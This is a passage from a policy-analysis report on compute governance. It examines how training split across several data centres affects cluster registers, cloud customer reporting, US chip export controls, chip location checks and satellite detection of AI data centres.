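Their argument about data traffic is more open to dispute. They argue that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave a large and regular flow between the sites. The flow would be large, since at the 6.4 Gbit/s needed for 4-bit updates every 100 steps, each campus would send about 6 million gigabytes in 90 days. Kryś and colleagues are less confident that the flow would be regular, and think a developer could probably disguise the pattern.

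Seferis and Fist also doubted that low-communication methods would scale, because the tests they cited used models of up to a billion parameters. That reason is weaker now that developers have trained models of 12 billion and 72 billion parameters this way. Seferis and Fist acknowledged that their own method would fail if parts of a model could train almost independently. Their argument relies on assumptions about what providers can record, and they did not test the method on real records.

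The method also depends on identifying customers correctly. It adds up jobs for each customer separately, so if five subsidiaries signed the five contracts, the total would be correct only if the providers had traced all five to the same owner. The ownership check is therefore as important as the technical measurements.

### Privacy and commercial secrecy

US antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim point out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have approved of companies sharing information about cyber threats. They recommend similar guidance for compute, or a law if guidance isn't enough. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This would identify a customer who uses five providers, but someone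 would still have to add up the operations the customer ran on all five.

Commercial secrecy is a serious obstacle because some cloud companies compete with their own customers. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which develops rival models. If Amazon, another of Anthropic's suppliers, shared its records with Google, Google could work out how much computing power Anthropic had. Companies want this information. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity in 2025 relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI gave investors its estimate of that capacity.

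Sending the records to a government body instead of to competitors would avoid this problem, but it would create a very sensitive database and would work only to the extent that governments cooperated. Seferis and Fist consider the technical side easy and think the main difficulty is getting the US, the EU and China to agree on a common procedure.

The loss of personal privacy is smaller, as long as the scheme applies only to very large customers. Usage records describe companies, and the providers wouldn't have to read anyone's data. The identity files are more intrusive, since Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses and birth dates of owners and senior staff.

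### Ordinary use of several clouds

The leading developers already rent computing from several providers, which is the pattern a structuring detector looks for. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic relied mostly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added CoreWeave and SpaceX/xAI in 2026. Other companies own virtually all the chips that these two developers use. Neither developer needs to hide its size, and a single supplier might not be able to meet its demand.

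Large AI developers use so much compute that a threshold on combined use would reveal little about their activities. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, these could perform 10^26 operations in under two days. A system that flagged every customer whose total passed 10^26 operations would flag OpenAI all year round, whether it was training a new model, running experiments or answering users.

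Intent separates structuring from ordinary use, as it does with bank deposits, but billing records don't show intent. A regulator could instead compare the providers' records with a declaration in which the developer lists its providers and the sites working on each large run. Cloud accounts that matched the declaration would need no further attention. If rented sites were exchanging large amounts of data that no declared run explained, the regulator would have a reason to ask about it. Providers would not have to guess why a customer had chosen several clouds.

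The regulator would also have to decide whether computing used to run a developer's models on a cloud service counts as the developer's use or the cloud company's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on computing that may amount to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, and OpenAI does not pay for it. Anthropic does pay for the computing when Amazon or Google offers its models. The same activity would therefore appear under Microsoft's name in the first case and Anthropic's in the second. This matters less for training than for inference, but a provider's totals combine the two unless the provider can tell them apart.

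Three other leading developers, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, would not appear as customers because they get their chips from their parent companies. Egan and Heim suggested extending the duties to large companies' internal use, but those companies would then be checking themselves.

### Whether the providers are few enough to watch

Heim and Konstantin Pilz, another compute governance researcher, told Transformer in 2025 that fears about multi-site training were overstated. They said only around a dozen companies owned data centres that could supply a frontier run, even one spread over several locations. A government could track the largest companies' chip purchases, and an information-sharing programme between cloud companies could catch a customer who split a run among them.

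Epoch AI's data fits this argument for the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have six main suppliers between them. The list changes quickly, though. Two of Anthropic's four suppliers were new in 2026, and one of them, CoreWeave, also serves OpenAI. A regulator would have to update its list every year, but it would still be short.

A newcomer renting at this scale would also be hard to overlook. The developer in the example would pay $130 million per campus, which would make it a major customer for almost any cloud company. Egan and Heim note that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve negotiations with a sales team, so even a small provider would have met the people behind the order.

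The argument is weaker for runs somewhat below the frontier. One campus in the example has about 0.2% as much computing power as all the chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, enough to train a model the size of most Claude releases in 2026. More than a dozen companies can probably supply that much. Smaller providers are also starting to sell the services a split run needs. WhiteFiber, for example, sells a service that joins two data centres into one cluster. These smaller providers may have fewer staff to investigate customers, and the 2024 proposal would not have covered those outside the United States unless they resold an American service.

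Transformer described reinforcement learning as the main threat to its conclusion, because it could reduce the need for large facilities and new fibre. It would also make a provider's records harder to interpret. A campus that only generates a model's attempts at tasks is running inference, so its provider could easily mistake the developer for a company serving users.

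## Export controls and checks on where chips are

The United States has neither a cluster register nor a finished KYC rule, but it has restricted exports of AI chips since October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department office that proposed the 2024 reporting rule, runs these controls. They apply when someone ships a chip abroad, resells it there or puts it to a new use. Officials then check the chip's destination and user, and they don't need to know which model it will train.

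Export controls and checks on chip location are harder to rely on when a developer spreads one training run over several countries, because the model is sent between countries several times an hour even though the chips stay where the law allows them.

### What a licence depends on

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 at either 8-bit or 16-bit precision, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about precision in Executive Order 14110.

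Whether a controlled chip needs a licence depends first on its destination. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) built on the first controls of October 2022, which were aimed mainly at China. China is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts their number at more than 20.

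Export controls also depend on the end user. BIS lists organisations that exporters can't supply without a licence, even in countries where exports wouldn't otherwise need one. It extended these controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations, but BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) paused that extension for a year.

Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Some exporters doubted that this rule was still in force, so BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it applies to all destinations outside the United States. A Chinese developer that bought chips to spread a training run over campuses in five countries outside the United States would need a licence for every campus, because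 the rule depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is based.

BIS has become more lenient about some exports to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to American customers. It must also list remote users from China and several other countries, and show that the buyer will screen its customers.

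The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Under the cap, up to 150,000 H200s could go to China for every 300,000 that Nvidia shipped to American customers, enough for the five-campus example. However, BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants the same chips for a site abroad. Such a company could therefore get licences more easily for five campuses in China than for one in Malaysia.

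### The diffusion rule of January 2025

Shortly before President Biden left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have exempted close allies and capped the chips that most other countries could receive. The cap for each country would have been 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

Under the diffusion rule, trusted companies could have received more chips. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had already introduced advance approval for data centre operators, so that exporters could supply them quickly. The diffusion rule divided this approval into two kinds. According to BIS's answers to companies' questions, an operator with national approval would have had its own allocation in the host country. Chips for an operator with universal approval wouldn't have counted against the country's cap.

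One campus in the example has a TPP of about 475 million, or 60% of the country cap. All five campuses together would have had three times the TPP allowed in one capped country, but five capped countries could each have hosted one. The caps would have limited the hardware in each country, but not a training run that used hardware in several.

The diffusion rule also controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The run in the example passes that threshold on day 20. After that, sending updated weights to a campus abroad could have required a licence, unless an exception applied.

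BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule, so nobody tested how this would work. A rule BIS issued in November 2026 formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The present system has no worldwide country caps and relies on country groups, checks on end users and headquarters, and a new control on data centres that rent out chips.

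### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity through the cloud wasn't an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries where sending the chips themselves required a licence. For example, a Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could rent them in a third country.

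The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to export chips, reexport them (send them from one foreign country to another) or transfer them within a foreign country, if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total. The licence still concerns the chips, so the legal change is narrower than treating remote access as an export, which is how AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news item about the research firm of that name, describes it.

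The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could perform roughly 2.3×10^24 operations, about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Each campus in the example has almost 40 times the limit, so the rule would cover a Chinese customer renting any one of them, even if officials didn't know about the other four.

For smaller sites, the rule also adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition groups distant sites by how they work together, while the cluster register that BIS proposed in 2024 relied on the speed of their connections. If link speed plays no part in the definition, slow links alone wouldn't exempt a low-communication training run.

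It is still uncertain whether such a run meets the definition. Sites that train separately for 1,000 seconds and then merge their results are working on one model, but a company could dispute that they operate as a unified whole. Unrelated owners of two data centres may also not know that they are serving the same run. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and how sites are added up.

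The rule also covers changes of use, so a data centre that imported chips to serve local companies may need a licence before it gives a large Chinese customer access to them. Data centres that already serve such customers must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

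BIS has also started requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Shipments to qualifying customers with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report them.

CyberScoop quotes BIS as saying the restrictions should make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. But the threshold measures processing power, so it seems to apply equally to inference. SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese developers may train at home and run inference abroad. In reinforcement learning, that inference can be part of training. A rule limited to training would have required officials to tell the two apart.

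### One run in five countries

Suppose the five campuses are in the United States, France, Japan, Malaysia and Brazil. The table shows what the December 2026 rules require before chips go to each campus, leaving aside exceptions.

| Campus | American developer buys the chips | French developer buys the chips | Chinese developer buys the chips | Chinese developer rents the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
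| United States | No export | No export | No export | Apparently outside the November rule |
| France and Japan | No licence | No licence | Licence, with denial presumed | Licence |
| Malaysia and Brazil | No licence, but the exporter reports | Licence | Licence, with denial presumed | Licence |

The headquarters rules work well across borders, since a Chinese developer faces much the same obstacle in Brazil as in France. But an American developer can lawfully set up all five campuses, and a French developer can too if it gets licences for two of them. These rules don't require either developer to tell BIS that the campuses are training a single model.

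During training, the campuses in the five countries synchronise by exchanging updates, and each normally ends up with a full copy of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is a 2-terabyte file that can leave a country in less than half an hour over a 10 Gbit/s connection. Moving the 30,000 chips that helped to produce it would take trucks, customs papers and a new building with a large power supply. Export rules on hardware depend on chips being harder to move than files, and they give officials little control over a model after training.

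Three situations are easy to confuse here, because in each of them a developer gets computing power across a border.

In the first case, someone moves chips unlawfully. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At the example's 1.6 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 940,000 H100s, six times as many as the five campuses hold. Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny, reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion. CyberScoop reports suspicions, but no proof, that some of those chips went to China. Distributed training makes smuggling more useful because a developer could combine several shipments that are each too small for a frontier run.

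In the second case, a developer rents chips that stay abroad. Nobody has diverted any hardware, so a location check would find the chips where they should be. The November rule addresses this case by focusing on the customer.

The third case is the five-campus run of the American or French developer. The developer's chip locations and customers are all lawful, so export officials have no violation to find. A government that wants to oversee this run needs a different kind of rule, such as a training-compute threshold that applies to the developer.

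### Three bills on chip exports

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could regulate remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. BIS relied on the 2018 act for its November rule, so it didn't need the bill to restrict data centres in third countries. The bill would still expand BIS's authority, because the November rule applies only when a chip is exported or transferred abroad. It doesn't cover a chip that stays in Virginia, even if a Chinese company rents it.

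In June 2026, lawmakers proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The Chip Security Act targets chip smuggling. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips going to or moving within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chips.

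These options differ greatly in strength. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a single type of mechanism would satisfy the bill, and that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the audit date could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection doesn't depend on a fine point of law.

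The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) calls this an escalation of the rivalry with China. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, the Senate was considering adding three chip bills to it, including the Chip Security Act. In early December, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass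 the export-control provisions (IANS, 2026, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*).

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. It would give people who report export violations part of any resulting fine. An employee who knew only that five lawful campuses were training one model could not claim a reward, because that is not an export violation.

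### Measuring how far away a chip is

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described a way to check a chip's location remotely in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
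3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip has answered this particular challenge.
4. The server converts the time between sending the number and receiving the answer into a maximum distance.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second. If a chip's reply arrives one millisecond after the overseer sends a request, the signal has travelled at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 100 km away. If the overseer doesn't know what kind of connection the signal used, the safer limit is 150 km, which is based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

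The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance implied by its response time, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment takes time to respond. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A fast response is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy.

Timing a chip's replies locates it precisely enough for many export checks. Singapore is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away and can't be in mainland China. The same reply couldn't show whether the chip was in Singapore or just across the strait in Malaysia. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area, and the overseer has to repeat the test because a chip can be moved afterwards.

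The location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key or controls the server that measures the time. A chip also can't respond if it is switched off or has no outside connection. A missing response would give an inspector a reason to visit, but it wouldn't show where the chip was.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Installation was optional. Nvidia planned to offer the software first for its Blackwell chips, which have better security features for this purpose than earlier generations. An optional tool can help honest companies keep track of their chips, but smugglers have no reason to install it, so the dispute over the Chip Security Act matters more than whether the software exists.

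Location checks would reveal little about a distributed run, even if they covered every chip. The signed answer identifies the chip, and the time it takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be. Neither depends on whether the chip is training a model, serving users or idle. All 150,000 chips in the example could pass the check every hour, and the results would be the same whether they were training one model or five.

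### Chip registries

A location check is more useful if the overseer knows where each chip ought to be. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international registry in which makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip. The registry would record each chip's unique identifier and current owner.

This would work better than a cluster register for multi-site training, because it would include the chips at even the smallest sites. A regulator could add up all the chips a company owned across its sites. Rented chips would still appear under the cloud company's name, so the regulator would need customer records to link them to a developer.

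The gap in a new registry would be chips already sold, because a maker's sales records identify the first buyers but not necessarily the present owners. The registry would therefore depend on owners to declare what they have. The five campuses in the example hold about 1% of the world's late-2025 stock, so a registry that recorded the other 99% could still miss enough chips for the whole training run, although the holders of the missing chips would have to bring them together or connect the sites where they were.

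The March text of the Chip Security Act has a similar limit. It covers chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so it doesn't clearly reach chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner. This gap would shrink as old chips failed and newer ones made up more of the total, but that would take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions registries as part of proposals for international control, and finds that such proposals are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage.

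### Whether a limit on quantity still works

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant because distributed training doesn't reduce the compute a model needs. A country with too few chips can't make up the shortfall by spreading them over several sites.

If low-communication training across five sites takes 1.4 times as much compute as training at one site, a developer would need 210,000 H100-equivalents in total, instead of 150,000, to get the same result in the same time. A chip shortage would then hurt a distributed run more than a single-site run. Developers also need chips after training to serve users.

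But this argument leaves out a second way in which single-site training made export controls more effective. Suppose a country has five separate stocks of 30,000 H100-equivalents. If each has to work alone, the largest run in 90 days is 9.2×10^25 operations. Together, they can match an ordinary run of 3.3×10^26 operations, even after the efficiency penalty. The country's largest effective run is then 3.6 times as large, with no new chip imports. Controls on quantity still limit the country's total stock, but spreading chips across sites no longer makes them so much less useful for training.

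Older chips can also contribute to a training run, since one run can combine different generations of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls assume officials can stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no way to do so. The controls restrict each product based on its own performance, and enough slower chips can match a smaller number of fast ones.

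Costs keep this from going very far. Matching one fast chip means buying four that run at a quarter of its speed, and older chips usually use more electricity per operation. Memory limits and the growing efficiency penalty also make combining five large stocks much more realistic than combining hundreds of small ones.

How well the argument holds depends on what the controls are for. They can keep a rival's total computing power below that of the leading American companies, and distributed training does little to change that. They are less able to stop a country from training a highly capable model at all. A single campus in the example would be enough for a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude releases. If SemiAnalysis's estimate is right, China may already have the chips for many such campuses.

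Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on the memory bandwidth and latency of chips and on the networking equipment inside each server. Memory bandwidth is already one of the two limits in BIS's January 2026 policy for China. A developer couldn't avoid these limits by adding more sites, because the chips within each site still have to exchange data quickly.

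## Seeing mid-sized sites from outside

Registers, customer checks and export controls all depend on information from developers, chip owners, cloud companies or exporters. Outside observers can study data centres without this help, using satellite images, public records and company statements. These sources are open to foreign governments and small research groups as well as regulators.

Splitting a training run over mid-sized campuses makes each site somewhat harder for outside observers to find, but no harder to measure once found. It makes it much harder to tell which sites are working on the same run. An observer who has found and measured one giant campus knows the largest run that could take place there. With the five campuses in the example, an observer could find and measure every site without learning that they are training one model.

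### Finding a site

Epoch AI maintains a public database of AI data centres. It usually learns of a site from news, company announcements, social media or other databases, which may give only a city or county. Its analysts then search satellite images of the area. Free Sentinel-2 images show newly cleared land, and sharper commercial images show the equipment. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

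A large building could be a data centre, a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Power lines also help, but they can be misleading. Scher and colleagues note that public satellite images show the transmission lines of aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use about as much power as large data centres. They suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that it hasn't been converted into a data centre. An inspector inside the building would recognise a data centre immediately.

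Public records provide details that the images don't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the generators and their capacity. Permit applications may also include blueprints, an address and the owner's name. Grid operators sometimes publish large requests for power. In 2024, the grid operator MISO reported new loads, many of them large data centres.

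Company statements need checking against other evidence. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, compares announcements about a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. The builder, Khazna, said in late April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel structures seem not to have neared completion until August. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre when the company had permission for 15.

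FAS considers satellite images better for following construction at a known site than for finding a new one, because the buildings can look too generic. Discovery therefore often depends on someone mentioning the site first, and people talk less about smaller sites. The Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, had around 3,000 construction workers on site in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A 48 MW campus would need far fewer workers and attract less press. But a developer with five campuses has five sets of permits, neighbours and local officials, any of which could reveal the project.

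### Measuring a site

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling equipment is a good guide to a site's size. Epoch AI built a model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates how much heat a unit can remove from features such as its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. The analysts then calculate the site's IT power, which is the power that its computing equipment uses:

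IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one building of Google's Omaha data centre, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, and the water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure. At about 30 MW per tower, a campus in the example would need only two such towers. There would be much less equipment to notice, but fans of this size are still easy to see in commercial images.

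In theory, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The analysts had already used those figures to adjust the model, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a 48 MW campus, such an estimate would be between about 34 and 67 MW.

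If the errors in five such estimates are independent, they partly cancel, and the total for the five campuses would usually be within about 15% of the truth. But if all five campuses have the same cooling design and the model is wrong about it, the total is as uncertain as the estimate for each campus.

The worst errors come from mistaking one kind of equipment for another. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model produced an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They try to catch such mistakes by comparing sources. For the Abilene site they had six sources, which put each building's total power between 139 and 190 MW. A smaller site will probably have fewer sources to compare.

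Converting power into compute adds another uncertainty, because nobody can see the chips from outside. Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from the owner's known purchases and the date the site opened. The table shows how much the chip type matters, using figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha* and the main page of the database.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
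|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480 |
| Google Omaha, September 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 840 |
| SpaceXAI Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Google Omaha, projected for late 2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 2,290 |

Each megawatt at Omaha in 2028 would support almost five times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger. An analyst who assumes the wrong chips can therefore make a larger error than one who misjudges the cooling. This problem is the same whether training uses one campus or five, unless the smaller campuses have less familiar owners.

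Thermal images can show whether a finished building is operating. SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, flew a drone over a 50 MW building at the Vineland data centre. The building is almost the same size as a campus in the example. Its reported start date was October 2025 and its rooftop cooling units were in place, but they were all cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running.

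Satellites can now take thermal images too. SatVu (2025) published one at 3.5-metre resolution that showed activity at a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. That data centre belongs to a bitcoin mining company, so heat is evidence of computing but not of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

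### The 10-megawatt figure

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones.

Their reasoning starts from cooling costs, because large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small data centre is unusual. By contrast, a facility of around 1 MW uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

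The direct evidence is more limited and comes from a single source, Joshua Clymer's openly published program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are also very little evidence. The detection rate does not account for false alarms, which matter a great deal when searching a whole country.

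Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis, that more effort might reveal smaller facilities, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones. The figure is best read as a size at which detection has worked, not as the minimum detectable size.

Each campus in the example draws 48 MW, nearly five times the 10 MW figure. To bring every site down to 10 MW, the developer would have to spread the 150,000 chips over 24 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten assume 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.6 in the example, and on their assumption 15 sites would be enough. More efficient chips would reduce the number further, so the amount of compute that fits under a fixed megawatt limit grows each year.

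Spreading the run over 24 sites would take about 1.9 times as much compute as running it on one, compared with 1.4 times for five, if the efficiency penalty that Epoch AI calculated for low-communication training follows the same trend. The developer would also have to build and staff 19 more sites than for a five-site run. An overseer would need other evidence to find the sites, such as the electricity records that *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines.

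The type of building can matter as much as its power. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI cannot apply its cooling model to it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space. Smaller data centres may also occupy part of an existing commercial or industrial building, so FAS limits its guidance mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, where it expects the usual features to be clear. A 48 MW campus falls just below that range.

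Location also affects how much an analyst can learn about a site. Substations in the United States usually stand in the open, while those in China and the Gulf states are often inside buildings. Clouds can block the view in rainy regions. Many governments publish fewer permits than American ones do, so an analyst studying a site outside the United States may have only satellite images to work from. Epoch AI still estimated the power and compute of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, using satellite images, company disclosures and its own cooling model. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) includes a map of AI data centres across China.

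All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide anything. If owners deliberately conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes each of the five campuses. They stress that this part of their analysis is very uncertain. The possibility of hidden facilities is a serious problem for a treaty between rivals, but it matters less for a company that splits its run for commercial reasons.

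### The compute missing from the database

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the database's coverage at 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites. By 3 December, the list had grown to 99 sites and the coverage estimate to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate both the compute at each site and the world's total.

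Much of the other half seems to be missing from the database because analysts have not added it yet, rather than because it is invisible. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an earlier version that covered only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, and the database has grown since then mostly because analysts added more sites. Epoch AI generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest ones, and most of the sites it covers are in the United States. It also says that sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

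Ownership figures support this reading. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share has stayed about the same, at least 25% of global compute belongs to these companies and is at sites missing from the database, even if they own every site in it. That would be nearly half of the uncovered compute, and a government could ask these five well-known companies about it directly.

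Chips with no identified owner should worry an overseer more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Another 1.1 million went to Chinese owners, and about 3.4 million went to smaller companies and unknown buyers. They think further work could trace most of these 3.4 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Even if many of those are older and slower than an H100, they could be enough for several runs like the one in the example. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimates for China, so the true number without a known owner or location is probably higher.

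A mid-sized campus is more likely than a giant one to be missing from the database. The 99 sites in the database average about 206 MW of capacity including cooling, more than four times what one campus in the example draws. If all the uncovered compute were in campuses of the example's size, there would be roughly 400 to 500 of them. Checking that many would be a lot of work for a research group but manageable for a government, especially since many of the owners are already known.

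### Telling which sites share a run

Epoch AI's database is not designed to show which sites work together. Epoch AI defines a data centre as one or more nearby buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, with the same hardware owner or operator. The buildings "may or may not be networked together". Five campuses far apart would therefore appear as five entries, even if they were training one model together.

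Analysts often don't know who is using a site. Epoch AI's entry for Google Omaha estimates the site's power and compute and names Google as the chips' owner, but labels the listed user, Google DeepMind, "speculative". Contracts between developers and cloud companies often keep the use of a particular site secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, but these totals don't show how a developer divides a training run between sites. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A large site could therefore be used for something quite different, such as recommending videos.

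Having all the chips on one campus doesn't prove that they share a run either. Lee calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. But an observer can at least calculate the maximum compute that a run at a single site could use. In the example, each campus alone falls just short of 10^26 FLOP and all five together far exceed it, so the observer's conclusion depends on whether to add up the sites.

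Dedicated fibre is the most visible evidence that separate sites should be counted together. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that a developer with many small sites would still have to connect them through large construction projects, which governments could easily track. In the same article, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. Heim and Pilz's argument is sound for ordinary synchronous training, but with low-communication training the five campuses could use business internet connections, with no new construction. A fibre link also has other uses, so its existence shows only that two sites could train together.

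Common ownership narrows the search, but the largest companies own so many sites that an observer can't use it to identify a particular group of five. It doesn't help if the developer rents its campuses from different cloud companies.

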